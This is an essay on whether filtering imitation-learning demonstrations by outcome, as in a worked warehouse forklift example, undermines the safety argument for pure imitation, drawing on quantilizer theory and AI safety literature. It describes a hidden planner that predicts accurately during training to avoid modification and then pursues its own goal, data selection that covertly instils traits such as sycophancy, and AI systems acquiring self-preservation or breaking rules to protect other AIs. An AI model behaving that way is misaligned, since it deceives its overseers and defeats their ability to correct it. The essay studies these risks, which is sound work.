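# Does light outcome filtering preserve the safety argument for pure imitation?

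## What changes when an imitator learns only from the better examples?

In imitation learning, a model learns a task by copying recorded examples of someone doing it. Each recording is a demonstration, which *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) defines as a sequence of states paired with the action the demonstrator took in each. Robots learn to sort packages and open cabinets from recordings of people steering them by remote control. Language models learn in much the same way during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they predict the next piece of a human-written text. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how the observation that the next letter is "a" turns directly into the behavior of writing "a" in that context, without any reward.

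AI safety researchers are interested in imitation because a system that only copies people seems unlikely to do much that people never do. But engineers seldom train a model on everything they record. They throw out clumsy and failed attempts, and sometimes they rank the recordings by their results and keep only the best. Whether the safety argument still holds depends on how this filtering changes the model.

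### Counting every example once

Suppose a warehouse records 1,000 jobs in which a driver moves a pallet by forklift from the dock to a shelf. In 50 of them, the driver skips a safety check at a blind corner and finishes faster than usual. In another 100, the driver stops to clear obstacles out of other drivers' way and finishes slower than usual. The remaining 850 jobs are ordinary.

The plainest way to train on these recordings is behavior cloning, which *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) calls the backbone of modern robot manipulation. At every step of every recording the model assigns a probability to each action the driver might take next. It then pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the driver did take. Training adjusts the model until the average penalty is as small as possible:

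L = − average of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in state s.

At the blind corner, 950 drivers check and 50 do not. Assume the model can't observe anything beforehand that separates the two groups. A model that puts 99% on checking pays an average penalty of about 0.240 (in natural logarithms), largely because it gives the 50 skipped checks a probability of only 1%. At 95% the penalty is about 0.199, the lowest possible. So the ideal imitator reproduces the proportions, skipping the check one time in twenty, instead of always choosing the more common behavior.

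The base distribution is the set of rates at which each behavior occurs in the unfiltered recordings. Pure imitation means training a model only to predict the demonstrator, with every demonstration counted equally, whether or not the job went well.

Counting every example equally can also allow large errors on rare behaviors. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) splits the training penalty into one term for each behavior and shows that each term is weighted by that behavior's share of the data. The model's error on a single behavior can therefore be as large as the total penalty divided by that share. For a behavior that makes up a tenth of the data, such as clearing obstacles, that is ten times the total.

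Parekh and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block from the left, middle or right of a table. With 21 demonstrations for each position, the arm learned all three. When they cut one position to 9 demonstrations and raised the other two to 27, keeping the total at 63, success at the neglected position fell significantly. They point out that uncommon cases can still be important, such as jaywalkers, who are very rare in driving data. A real imitator trained on limited data will tend to copy the helpful drivers less faithfully than the ideal one would, even before any filtering.

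(Standard training counts recorded steps and not whole jobs, so a slow job with many steps weighs somewhat more than a quick one. The warehouse arithmetic ignores this.)

### Why people filter

A pure imitator copies people's mistakes as often as people make them. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, name the usual sources of bad robot recordings: human error, the constraints operators work under, and operators' uneven skill. Bad recordings can also cause mistakes that they don't contain. Belkhale and colleagues explain how a small error in one action puts a robot into a state that no demonstrator was ever in, where its next action is likely to be worse, and so on until the task fails. In several sets of human recordings, they found that robots trained on less consistent demonstrators often performed worse. Their analysis also gives a good reason to prefer fast demonstrations,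 as long as the actions in them are no harder to copy, because errors have fewer steps to build up over.

Imitation also limits performance. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) write in *π∗0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, that policies trained by imitation "at best, can only be as performant as the demonstration data". This slightly overstates what pure imitation can achieve, because it copies the whole mix of demonstrators, not just the best of them. A perfect copy of the 1,000 warehouse jobs would be exactly as quick, on average, as the drivers were.

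Byrnes made a harsher version of the complaint in 2025, arguing that a safety proposal that relied on pure imitation would lose too much capability to work. A person who meets an unfamiliar problem keeps learning for weeks and months, while a model that imitates the person captures only a snapshot. Byrnes compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Copying AlphaZero at grandmaster strength is easy, but Byrnes did not believe that imitation could copy the process that takes it from there to far beyond any grandmaster. The reply was that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. Neither side had an experiment that settled the question.

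Filtering doesn't help with Byrnes's problem, because a filter can only choose among things people have already done. It can, however, move a model from the average of its demonstrators toward the best of them, without new recordings or changes to the training method. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites an earlier robot benchmark in which dropping the worst demonstrations from a mixed set significantly improved the result.

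The closest real counterpart to the warehouse comes from Figure, a company that builds humanoid robots. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that staff excluded the slower, missed and failed demonstrations when training a robot to sort packages on a conveyor belt. The robot trained on the curated recordings achieved 40% better throughput with a third less data.

### The filter and what it leaves out

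An outcome filter keeps or drops each demonstration according to a score of its results, which in the warehouse is speed. Let q be the fraction of demonstrations kept. Pure imitation has q = 1, a light filter has q close to 1, and a filter that keeps the faster half of the jobs has q = 0.5. One half is a natural case to examine because engineers use it. Lee and colleagues score each recording by estimating how much it helps a model predict a few known good ones. When they don't know how many of the recordings are successes, they keep half of the dataset by default.

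Some methods give every recording a weight that rises with its score, instead of keeping some recordings and dropping the rest. These methods are harder to reason about than a hard cut, but Amin and colleagues also regard them as "a kind of filtered imitation" because the weights of the poorer recordings shrink to almost nothing.

The score is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Everything that matters about a behavior and that the score leaves out is its hidden value, which can be good or bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as a sum,

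U\*(a) = U(a) + I(a),

where U\* is how good action a really is, U is the explicit part that the designers managed to write down (the score), and I is the implicit part that they did not (the hidden value). In the warehouse, skipping the check has a good score and a bad hidden value, and clearing obstacles has the reverse. The gap can be much wider than that. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program with the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash.

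People who filter by hand often correct for hidden value without calling it that. Figure's staff deliberately kept recordings in which the operator had to recover from a slip, as long as the surroundings caused the slip and not the operator. Recoveries take time, so a filter on raw speed would have tended to discard them. An automatic score doesn't make this kind of correction. According to *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, nobody had properly compared the automatic signals to see whether they catch the recordings that spoil a robot's behavior or merely the ones that look odd.

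### How far a filter can shift behavior

There is a simple limit on what a filter can do to the mix. Take N demonstrations, of which a share p shows some behavior. That makes pN demonstrations of it. The filter keeps qN demonstrations in all. Even if every demonstration of the behavior passes, its new share is at most

pN / qN = p / q.

Keeping the top fraction q of examples can multiply the share of any behavior by at most 1/q. Keeping half can at most double it, and keeping a tenth can at most multiply it by ten. Carey proves the same limit for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution as ranked by a score. The limit holds for any score, however badly chosen, and for any behavior, including ones nobody thought to look for. It is also the starting point for a guarantee about how much harm a quantilizer can do.

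Most behaviors will not reach the limit. The filter multiplies a behavior's share by s/q, where s is the fraction of its demonstrations that pass. Suppose only 30 of the 50 demonstrations that skip the check rank in the faster half. Then s is 0.6, and their share rises from 5% to 6%. If skipping the check made no difference to speed, about half of them would pass and their share would stay near 5%.

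In the worst case, all 50 rank at the very top. I also assume that the 100 drivers who clear obstacles are all in the slower half.

| Kept fraction q | Jobs kept | Skipped checks among them | Share of skipped checks | Jobs with obstacles cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0 |

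Filtering doesn't change the number of skipped checks, but it removes jobs in which the person did the check, so skipped checks make up a larger share of what remains. When the filter keeps only the top twentieth, a perfect imitator of the remaining recordings skips the check every time, even though each one shows a person really at work.

The loss in the last column is easier to overlook. The factor s/q can't exceed 1/q, but it can fall to zero, so even a light filter can eliminate a behavior. The helpful drivers are gone at q = 0.5, and they may disappear under a much lighter filter. If their jobs happen to be the 100 slowest, dropping only the slowest tenth removes all of them, while the share of skipped checks rises from 5% to about 5.6%. A warehouse manager who watched only for new dangers would probably miss this loss.

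If Figure had a third less data only because it dropped recordings, q was about two thirds, and no operator behavior could have become more than 1.5 times as common. That would put Figure's case between the first two rows of the table.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) contains the best-known argument that imitation is safe. Training pushes an advanced imitator toward "indistinguishability from humans", and no human has ever taken control of humanity and then let it die out. Training on the faster half of the jobs instead pushes the model to be indistinguishable from the warehouse's drivers when they were quick. Every kept job is still something a person did, and no behavior is more than twice as common as before. But in the worst case, skipped checks are twice as common and the helpful drivers are gone, because of a number the warehouse chose to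 get faster jobs. Does training on the top half still count as imitation in the sense that made imitation look safe?

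## Why might pure imitation be safe in the first place?

There are two arguments that pure imitation is safe, and writers who start with one often finish with the other. On the closeness view, imitation is safe because the imitator's behavior stays close to human behavior. On the no-objective view, it is safe because nothing in training refers to the results of the imitator's actions. The closeness view is compatible with a light filter, which changes behavior only a little, but the no-objective view gives a reason to reject any filter based on results, however light.

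### Staying close to people

Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) give the clearest argument for the closeness view. They argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever had total control over humanity, and very few people who got it would accept human extinction, so an imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human. An advanced imitator probably imitates humans well, so it probably wouldn't do both.

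One objection is that nobody has ever had total power, so the historical record can't show what a person would do with it. However, an imitator copies people's limits along with their wishes. Cohen and Hutter consider a model that is writing a story in which a superintelligence conquers the world. The human author it imitates doesn't know how to do that, so the story can only describe the conquest in outline, and the plan in it wouldn't work in reality. The objection is stronger if people hand power to the imitator, because the safety argument then depends on what a typical person would do with that power. Nobody knows, though it seems fairly safe to guess that a typical person would not let everyone die.

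The argument covers only the worst outcome. A perfect copy of the warehouse drivers still skips the safety check one time in twenty.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper defending the premise that the learner imitates well. They answer six arguments against it, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that hijacks its output. One of the six, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, supposes that the trained network contains a planner with its own goal. During training the planner makes the network predict people accurately so that training leaves it unchanged, and after deployment it pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner's only useful job during training is to approve the answer of whatever part of the network works out what a human would do, and that this job requires no intelligence. Training should therefore tend to replace the planner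 with something that always approves, or reuse it for better prediction. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture.

This reply doesn't appeal to closeness at all. It appeals to what training rewards, which is accurate prediction and nothing else. So the best case for the closeness view borrows from the no-objective view. The borrowed part survives filtering, too. A model that learns from the faster half of the jobs still gets its whole training signal from predicting drivers, and a scheming planner is as useless for that as before. (A filter does strengthen another of the six arguments, David Krueger's suggestion that "do the job optimally" may be simpler to learn than "do the job as a human would", because it removes the clumsy jobs that distinguish the two.)

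Cohen and Hutter (2021) gave a formal version of closeness in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator for help with whatever probability is left over. Suppose it is confident only that drivers check the corner at least 90% of the time and skip the check at least 3% of the time. It then checks 90% of the time, skips the check 3% of the time, and calls a driver the remaining 7%. For any event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, including a disaster, they proved an upper bound on its probability with the imitator in charge. The calls for help rapidly become rarer.

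Ordinary imitators have no such caution, which matters when another process optimizes against them. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning while penalizing them for straying from a purely predictive model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail to restrain an advanced agent, because a predictor that is uncertain about people can't rule out things those people would never do.

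### Having no goal about results

The no-objective view starts from the fact that random actions almost never accomplish anything impressive, so when an AI does something impressive, there has to be an explanation. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. The other is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled human would do and then does it. An imitator gets its competence without searching for ways to achieve results. Byrnes thinks that such a search, when powerful, is ruthless by default because it turns mild objectives into extreme ones, such as "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

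In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes roughly estimated how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. Before any training, a model might produce a particular difficult mathematical proof with a probability of 10^−50. That might rise to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, imitation supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement. Byrnes called these 2025 figures a guess. A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training. Byrnes had already accepted in 2025 that this could happen and that it would be a reason for more concern.

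A light filter has a weak effect on this scale. Keeping the top half of samples at most doubles the probability of any behavior, while the last stage of training in Byrnes's example multiplies the probability of the proof by 30.

Byrnes also explained how selection could undo the safety of imitation. A pretrained model has some nice behavior that stays nice, some nice behavior that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and a lot of incoherent or grumpy behavior. Feedback training selects for niceness, which removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behavior but leaves the ratio between the two kinds of nice behavior unchanged, because they look identical. Selecting for competence favors systems that succeed by any available means. Byrnes suggests that developers who select this way gain competence at an "exchange rate", meaning that the ratio of treacherous to genuinely nice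 behavior rises as competence does. By this reasoning, keeping the faster jobs adds a little competence and presumably raises that ratio only a little.

The 2023 forum essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, by tailcalled, argues that the source of an ability should matter for safety. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any amount of intelligence can serve any goal. The thesis applies to systems that search for results, since anyone can swap in a different goal and keep the search. But tailcalled argues that it breaks down for imitation. Human actions are worth copying because they are "already optimized for promoting human values". In the warehouse, a driver slows down at the blind corner to avoid hitting anyone. An imitator that learns to slow down there also picks up some of the driver's purpose, though no one wrote that purpose into the training.

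This is the no-objective view's best case against filtering. Filtering for speed adds a second purpose after the drivers have finished, and the imitator learns only the habits that also serve it. The filter removes the habit of clearing obstacles, even though that habit served a human purpose well.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose the strictest rule against training on outcomes in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their proposed AI only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it may not reward, penalize, rank or select predictors based on what happens when they are deployed. For example, developers could not choose between two saved versions of the model by comparing their errors after deployment. The predictor may forecast consequences, as long as no consequence affects its training.

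Their reasoning is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors, and that a system which reliably produces such a pattern must have had some signal guiding it there. They express this as a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, that probability is at most one in a million. The bound is proven, but the claim that R and C are small rests on argument. R should be small because the coordinated patterns that make a predictor dangerous are rare. C should be small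 because training without any signal about consequences can favor dangerous predictors only by accident.

### How far the no-objective texts go

None of these writers explicitly says that any selection by results removes the safety of imitation. A reader can only construct a strict no-objective view by combining parts of their arguments, and some of those parts are incompatible.

Byrnes comes closest in spirit, by separating abilities that come from imitation from those that come from searching for results. But in 2026 Byrnes argues that imitators won't be ruthless because the humans they imitate aren't, which is an argument from closeness to humans. An exchange rate is also a matter of degree, so it doesn't support the idea that the first bit of selection defeats the safety argument.

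The essay on capabilities fits the strict view even less well. In it, tailcalled treats consequentialism as a very broad category that includes evolution, much of human thinking and gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts a network during any training, including imitation. Tailcalled concludes that consequentialism is the root of all capabilities. If so, a pure imitator's abilities also come indirectly from searching for results, and the safety of imitation can't depend on keeping such searches out of the imitator's history.

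A defender of the strict view could reply that what matters is whether the trained model has goals, regardless of what produced it. The forum writer porby takes this position in the discussion under *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism*. A system is goal agnostic if nobody could correctly describe it as having unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world. Porby thinks that some kinds of predictive training produce such systems, even though the training process is an optimizer and isn't goal agnostic. This exempts pure imitation from tailcalled's broad definition, but it may also exempt filtered imitation, because the filter is part of the process that makes the model, not part of the model.

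Bengio and colleagues set a strict rule, but it doesn't clearly cover outcome filters. The rule concerns what happens when someone deploys the predictor. A speed filter scores jobs that drivers finished before the model existed, so it doesn't literally break the rule. They also require that nobody construct the data adversarially to bring about a particular effect, and they leave such attacks outside their analysis. A warehouse that keeps only fast jobs is choosing data to get faster deliveries, though without hostile intent. Their bound doesn't help here either, because it limits how often training departs dangerously from what the data support, and a filter changes the data.

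Bengio and colleagues also don't think that pure imitation is safe. They think it is plausible that a model trained to continue human text picks up human drives such as self-preservation. *AI Safety* (2026), which builds on the same proposal, suggests that this could explain why some current AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs. Bengio and colleagues propose training the predictor on records that a particular person made a claim, so that it learns to explain what people say instead of saying it. Cohen co-wrote both their paper and the argument that imitation is probably existentially safe. The two positions are compatible, since a system can be harmfully self-interested in the way humans are without being likely to cause extinction, but both matter to anyone who wants a warehouse robot to obey a shutdown command.

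The strict view is attractive in practice because a total ban on selection by results is easy to state and fairly easy to check. A small amount of selection is acceptable only if its benefits justify the loss of safety, and Byrnes did not know whether that loss could ever be zero.

### Why pure imitation can't settle the matter

An ideal imitator of all 1,000 warehouse jobs does everything exactly as often as the drivers did, so it is as close to them as a model can be. Its training penalty contains no term for speed, so it has no objective about results and meets both conditions completely. If it drives for years without a serious accident, both camps can take that as confirmation of their view, so the record won't help the warehouse decide whether to start filtering.

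A model that imitates a machine can separate the two views, because it meets one condition and fails the other. Suppose a model learns only to predict the moves of AlphaZero at full strength. Its training has no signal about winning, yet it plays to win, and better than any human. Similarly, a good imitator of a ruthless agent with internet access would presumably be ruthless too, even though it learned by pure prediction.

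This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the no-objective view. Its defenders can add the requirement that the demonstrators weren't selected by results either. But people pursue results all the time, and employers select them for it. The warehouse probably hired some of its drivers for being quick. To allow these drivers and exclude the ruthless agent, a defender has to say that the drivers are ordinary people and the agent is nothing like a person, which is the closeness view again.

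Light filtering separates the views from the other side. It uses results, and it stays close to what people do.

### Four test cases

The disagreement is easiest to see in particular filters. In the first case below, the warehouse removes five drivers' jobs from the training data because those drivers rammed shelves on purpose. In the last, the warehouse trains a model on all the jobs, lets it drive, retrains it on the faster half of its runs, and repeats the driving and retraining ten times. The second column gives the largest factor by which any behavior's share can grow if the model copies its data perfectly each time.

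| Case | Largest growth of any behavior | Closeness view | Strict no-objective view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 5 malicious demonstrators in 1,000 | 1.005 times | Safety intact, or better | Depends on how the warehouse picks them out |
| Keep the fastest half | 2 times | Slightly weaker | Safety argument gone |
| Keep the fastest hundredth | 100 times | Much weaker | Safety argument gone |
| Filter the model's own runs, ten rounds at one half | 1,024 times | Weaker each round, and soon gone | Safety argument gone, most clearly of all |

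Dropping the malicious drivers looks harmless on the closeness view, and may even help. Cohen and Hutter assume that very few people would accept human extinction, and removing the malicious drivers leaves fewer who would. On the strict no-objective view, it matters how the warehouse identifies the five. In discussing how people rated ChatGPT's answers, tailcalled distinguishes judging actions from judging outcomes. The raters read a harmful suggestion and reasoned that it would be harmful, without following it to see what happened. Similarly, a manager who sees a driver aim at a shelf in a recording is judging the action, which is probably compatible with the strict view. Dropping every job with a damaged pallet would be judging the outcome, and would also remove honest accidents.

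The two middle cases are equally bad on the strict view, which is odd. Keeping a hundredth of the jobs leaves only ten, and could make the robot always do something that happened in just 1% of the original jobs, whereas keeping half could not. The closeness view easily distinguishes the two. Even keeping only the top hundredth doesn't add any takeovers to the data, because no driver took over the world in any of the 1,000 jobs. But the argument about extinction also assumes that the learner imitates well, which is much harder to believe of a model that has seen ten examples.

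The two views end up agreeing on repeated filtering. From the first round on, the filter works on recordings of a model driving, not a person. If the model makes a mistake no driver ever made and it happens to save time, the filter can keep it. The results of the model's own behavior then determine how it trains, which is the kind of feedback loop Bengio and colleagues want to rule out.

In the comments on the 2026 essay, Byrnes makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years and asked to invent new science. The models need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they keep whatever seems right, errors pile up until the whole system fails, so Byrnes argues that the selection has to depend on consequences. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text then gets weaker, until everything the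 models do comes from the selection. In the discussion of a later essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes considers a more modest loop, in which a program collects a model's new insights and retrains it on them. Byrnes credits any learning in this loop to the program and no longer counts it as imitation learning.

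## Is choosing examples by their results already optimization?

A warehouse that keeps the faster half of its recordings chooses by results, but it does so only once, and the recordings are of people, not the model. Whether that single pass counts as optimization depends partly on the meaning of the word, which AI safety researchers have used in two rather different senses.

### Selection and control

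*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) proposes dividing optimization into selection and control. Its example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm for searching very large sets of options. The algorithm builds a candidate, such as one complete setting of a neural network's weights, measures how good it is, and tries again. After many rounds it outputs a single choice. A bad candidate wastes only time, and trying it doesn't make later candidates any better or worse.

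The example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and a way to steer, and flies exactly one path. Each turn affects where the missile ends up and which turns remain possible. Nobody can observe how the other paths would have ended, so judging how well the missile steered means comparing its flight with imagined ones.

Demski's most basic case of selection is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others. Its power is limited because it runs only once. Natural selection gets much further because the survivors have offspring and the next round starts from them. The warehouse's filter can at most pick out the quickest of 1,000 jobs that drivers have already done, unless the warehouse also starts filtering the model's own runs.

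In a filtered imitator, the selection by speed happens in the data and is over before the model exists. Training then searches for weights that predict the drivers in the remaining jobs, and pure imitation involves the same kind of search with the same aim. When the model drives a real forklift, it steers as the missile does, with one route through the warehouse and no second try. A pure imitator does this too, since steering around a dropped pallet is part of what drivers do. The filter only changes how often the model copies one way of steering over another.

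Douglas, in *Optimisation*, similarly distinguishes behavior guided by predictions from behavior shaped by selection. A hacker gets into a secure system by predicting what will work, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, without intending to, because the ones without resistance died. Douglas warns that things shaped by selection generalize poorly outside the conditions that shaped them. A model trained on the faster jobs is fast for a similar reason, because the slow jobs were left out of its training data. But it learned to move pallets from people who do predict and plan, so its behavior is a mixture of the two kinds.

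### Does the trained model have to search for speed?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the source of the hidden-planner objection that Cohen and Hutter answered, defines an optimizer more narrowly. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

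A model trained on filtered data can be like the bottle cap. Suppose the warehouse builds a crude imitator, a table that lists every situation in the 500 fast recordings next to what the driver did. The filter determined which entries the table contains, but the table doesn't search for anything. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues write in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that such a table will never be an optimizer in their sense.

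Unlike a table, a neural network might learn to search, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives several reasons why. Search works well across varied situations. It is also compact, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to store than every turn of one long maze. And predicting people who plan might require something like planning inside the network. But these reasons also apply without the filter, because a model trained on all 1,000 jobs faces the same varied situations and the same drivers who plan. If the quicker drivers plan more than the slower ones do, the filter adds some pressure toward search, but it can at most double the share of planned jobs.

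Filtered imitation most naturally produces what *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls an amortized optimizer, a system that has learned a mapping from problems to solutions. A direct optimizer instead works to maximize a particular reward, for instance by assessing possible courses of action. The imitator of fast drivers has learned what fast drivers do at a blind corner, so it doesn't need to evaluate anything when it gets there.

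Demski thinks the internal-search definition leaves out too much. It excludes plants, and probably guided missiles, which can follow fixed formulas without comparing options. A learned system like that could still be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal. One of the researchers behind the definition defended it by arguing that a system that searches will keep pursuing its objective when it meets a very different input, while one that only steers is more likely to stop working. The researcher had little confidence in this argument, and conceded that behavior is what ultimately causes harm and that the group had found no good definition based on behavior alone. So if the warehouse could inspect its model and found no search for speed, it would have less reason to worry about scheming, but the blind corner would need as much watching as before.

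### How much selection is there in keeping half?

Selection is easier to measure than control. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by preference and asks what fraction of them is at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. On this measure, a solution that only one random try in a million would equal has 19.9 bits, as *How to measure optimisation power* calculates. For a filter that keeps a fraction q, the formula becomes

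bits of selection = log₂(1/q).

Keeping the top half is one bit, the top tenth about 3.3 bits, and the top hundredth about 6.6 bits. If Figure's filter kept two thirds of the recordings, it applied about 0.6 bits. (By Yudkowsky's measure, a job picked at random already has about 1.4 bits on average, from luck alone. The formula gives what the filter adds.)

For comparison, suppose that each pair of parents in a species has 16 offspring, of which two survive to reproduce. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* counts this as three bits of selection per generation. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, applies the same measure to hiring. Finding a one-in-a-million candidate takes about 20 bits, and an employer who tested everyone on Earth would get about 34. Each further bit doubles the number of candidates the employer must test, because it halves the share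 who pass.

The number of bits depends on the baseline. *How to measure optimisation power* notes that the definition isn't fully rigorous, because it doesn't say what a random try is. Random motor commands would almost never complete even the clumsiest forklift job in the warehouse. Byrnes's guess about the mathematical proof attributes about 156 bits to imitation, compared with one bit for the warehouse filter. One side can therefore argue that the filter adds little to what people do, and the other that it adds to something already very capable.

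### A perfect optimizer with one bit of output

A 2021 forum post by itaibn0, *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, seems to show that even a quantilizer, the agent that picks at random from the top fraction q, is effectively a dangerous optimizer. In the post, which is listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* index page, itaibn0 claims that for any goal a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to n = log₂(1/q) bits. A perfect optimizer always finds the best strategy available to it.

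The first half of the proof shows that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. The optimizer uses a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies, each a fair sample from the base distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ strategies belongs to the top fraction, so the first one that does will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. Its position in the list takes n bits plus a constant to write down, so the optimizer can specify the strategy by outputting that position.

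The quantilizer can also match the optimizer if the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions. Any strategy that fits into n bits then makes up at least a fraction 2^−(n+c) of the distribution, for some constant c. A quantilizer that samples only from the top fraction of that size will pick the optimizer's strategy or one just as good. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, since MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and weren't satisfied with the idea.

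The constant c matters a lot when q is one half and n is 1. If c is 10, it hardly changes the comparison for an optimizer with thousands of bits, but for an optimizer with a single bit, the comparison is with a quantilizer that keeps one job in 2,048. That is far stricter than a light filter, so the general proof gives no useful answer here.

In the warehouse case, a perfect optimizer with one bit can choose the faster of two jobs drawn at random from the 1,000. On average its choice will be faster than about 67% of all jobs, compared with 75% for a random job from the faster half. To reach 75%, it would have to choose the fastest of three jobs, which takes about 1.6 bits. In the worst case, where the 50 jobs with skipped checks are the 50 fastest, the one-bit optimizer picks one of them 9.75% of the time and the filter picks one 10% of the time.

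So the equivalence roughly holds at one bit, but it is not frightening. However intelligent the optimizer is, it can only choose between two things that drivers have done. A reply to the post makes the same point about people who steer a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. Picking at random from the best quarter of their attempts is equivalent to combining a human imitator with a superintelligence that can output only two bits. The reply adds that the two descriptions suggest different inner workings, which could matter for safety.

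The post's conclusion is more convincing when the base distribution is random behavior. Almost all random motor commands would leave a robot twitching on the floor, so a useful quantilizer would need a tiny q, and the equivalent optimizer would have a very long output. Jermyn (2022) concludes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. By that reasoning, a light filter adds a little power and therefore a little danger.

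### Why a single bit might still matter

The best argument for the strict view is that filtering by a score lets the score's errors influence the model's behavior, however small that influence is. Suppose the warehouse's timing system has a fault and records a job as finished when the driver sets the pallet down in front of the shelf. If the model learns from all 1,000 jobs, the fault has no effect on it. Once the warehouse filters by speed, the fault affects which jobs the model learns from, and pallets left on the floor can become up to twice as common in the training data.

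An experiment from September 2026 shows how much selecting training examples can change a model's behavior. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started with 740,000 preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Using a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues had introduced earlier that year, it gave a small language model an instruction describing a trait such as sycophancy, and scored each pair by how much the instruction increased the model's preference for the answer marked as better. Other models then trained on 25,000 pairs selected by this score. All of them showed more of the trait than before training, and more than after training on a random subset. According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, however, pairs selected this way look unrelated to the trait.

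Keeping 25,000 of 740,000 examples is about 4.9 bits of selection. That figure measures how far the filter can shift the share of any one behavior, but the choice of a whole dataset can carry far more information, so a low figure doesn't rule out the filter giving the model a personality. There are about 2⁹⁹⁵ ways to choose 500 jobs out of 1,000, so even the warehouse's one-bit filter could encode a pattern of up to 995 bits. Filtering by stopwatch doesn't exploit this, because nobody designed the stopwatch to produce a particular trait in the model. The worry is greater when the score comes from another AI model, whose preferences nobody fully understands. The experiment used preference training and a much stricter filter than keeping half, so it leaves open how much a light filter on ordinary demonstrations would transmit.

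The score can also change how the drivers work. In the discussion of *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), a commenter imagines teachers whose pay depends on whether their students' test scores pass a cutoff. Bad teachers will teach to the test, which good teachers can pass without doing so. Another participant replies that all the teachers might exploit the test as far as they can. Forklift drivers who know that only fast jobs get into the training data could likewise skip checks to save time. If competition among drivers raises the share of skipped checks from 5% to 15%, the filter can then double it to 30%. The limit of 1/q still holds, but it applies to the 15% rate, which the filter has already raised. The warehouse can avoid this by making the recordings before choosing the score.

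Finally, selection by results has no natural stopping point. The manager's reasons for keeping half will probably also support keeping 45%, and then 40%. A rule against any selection by results avoids this problem. Carey's post gives the rule some formal support, since only exact imitation keeps a guarantee if the hidden value of actions can be arbitrarily good or bad. But many sensible limits are arbitrary in this way. A warehouse can set a speed limit of 10 kilometers per hour without being able to explain why 11 is too fast, and it can also commit to a value of q before it sees any results.

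### People have already done the selecting

The strict view is hard to apply even to unfiltered recordings, because employers already choose drivers partly for their results. If a warehouse hires the best one in eight applicants on a driving test, it applies three bits of selection before recording begins, compared with one bit for the filter.

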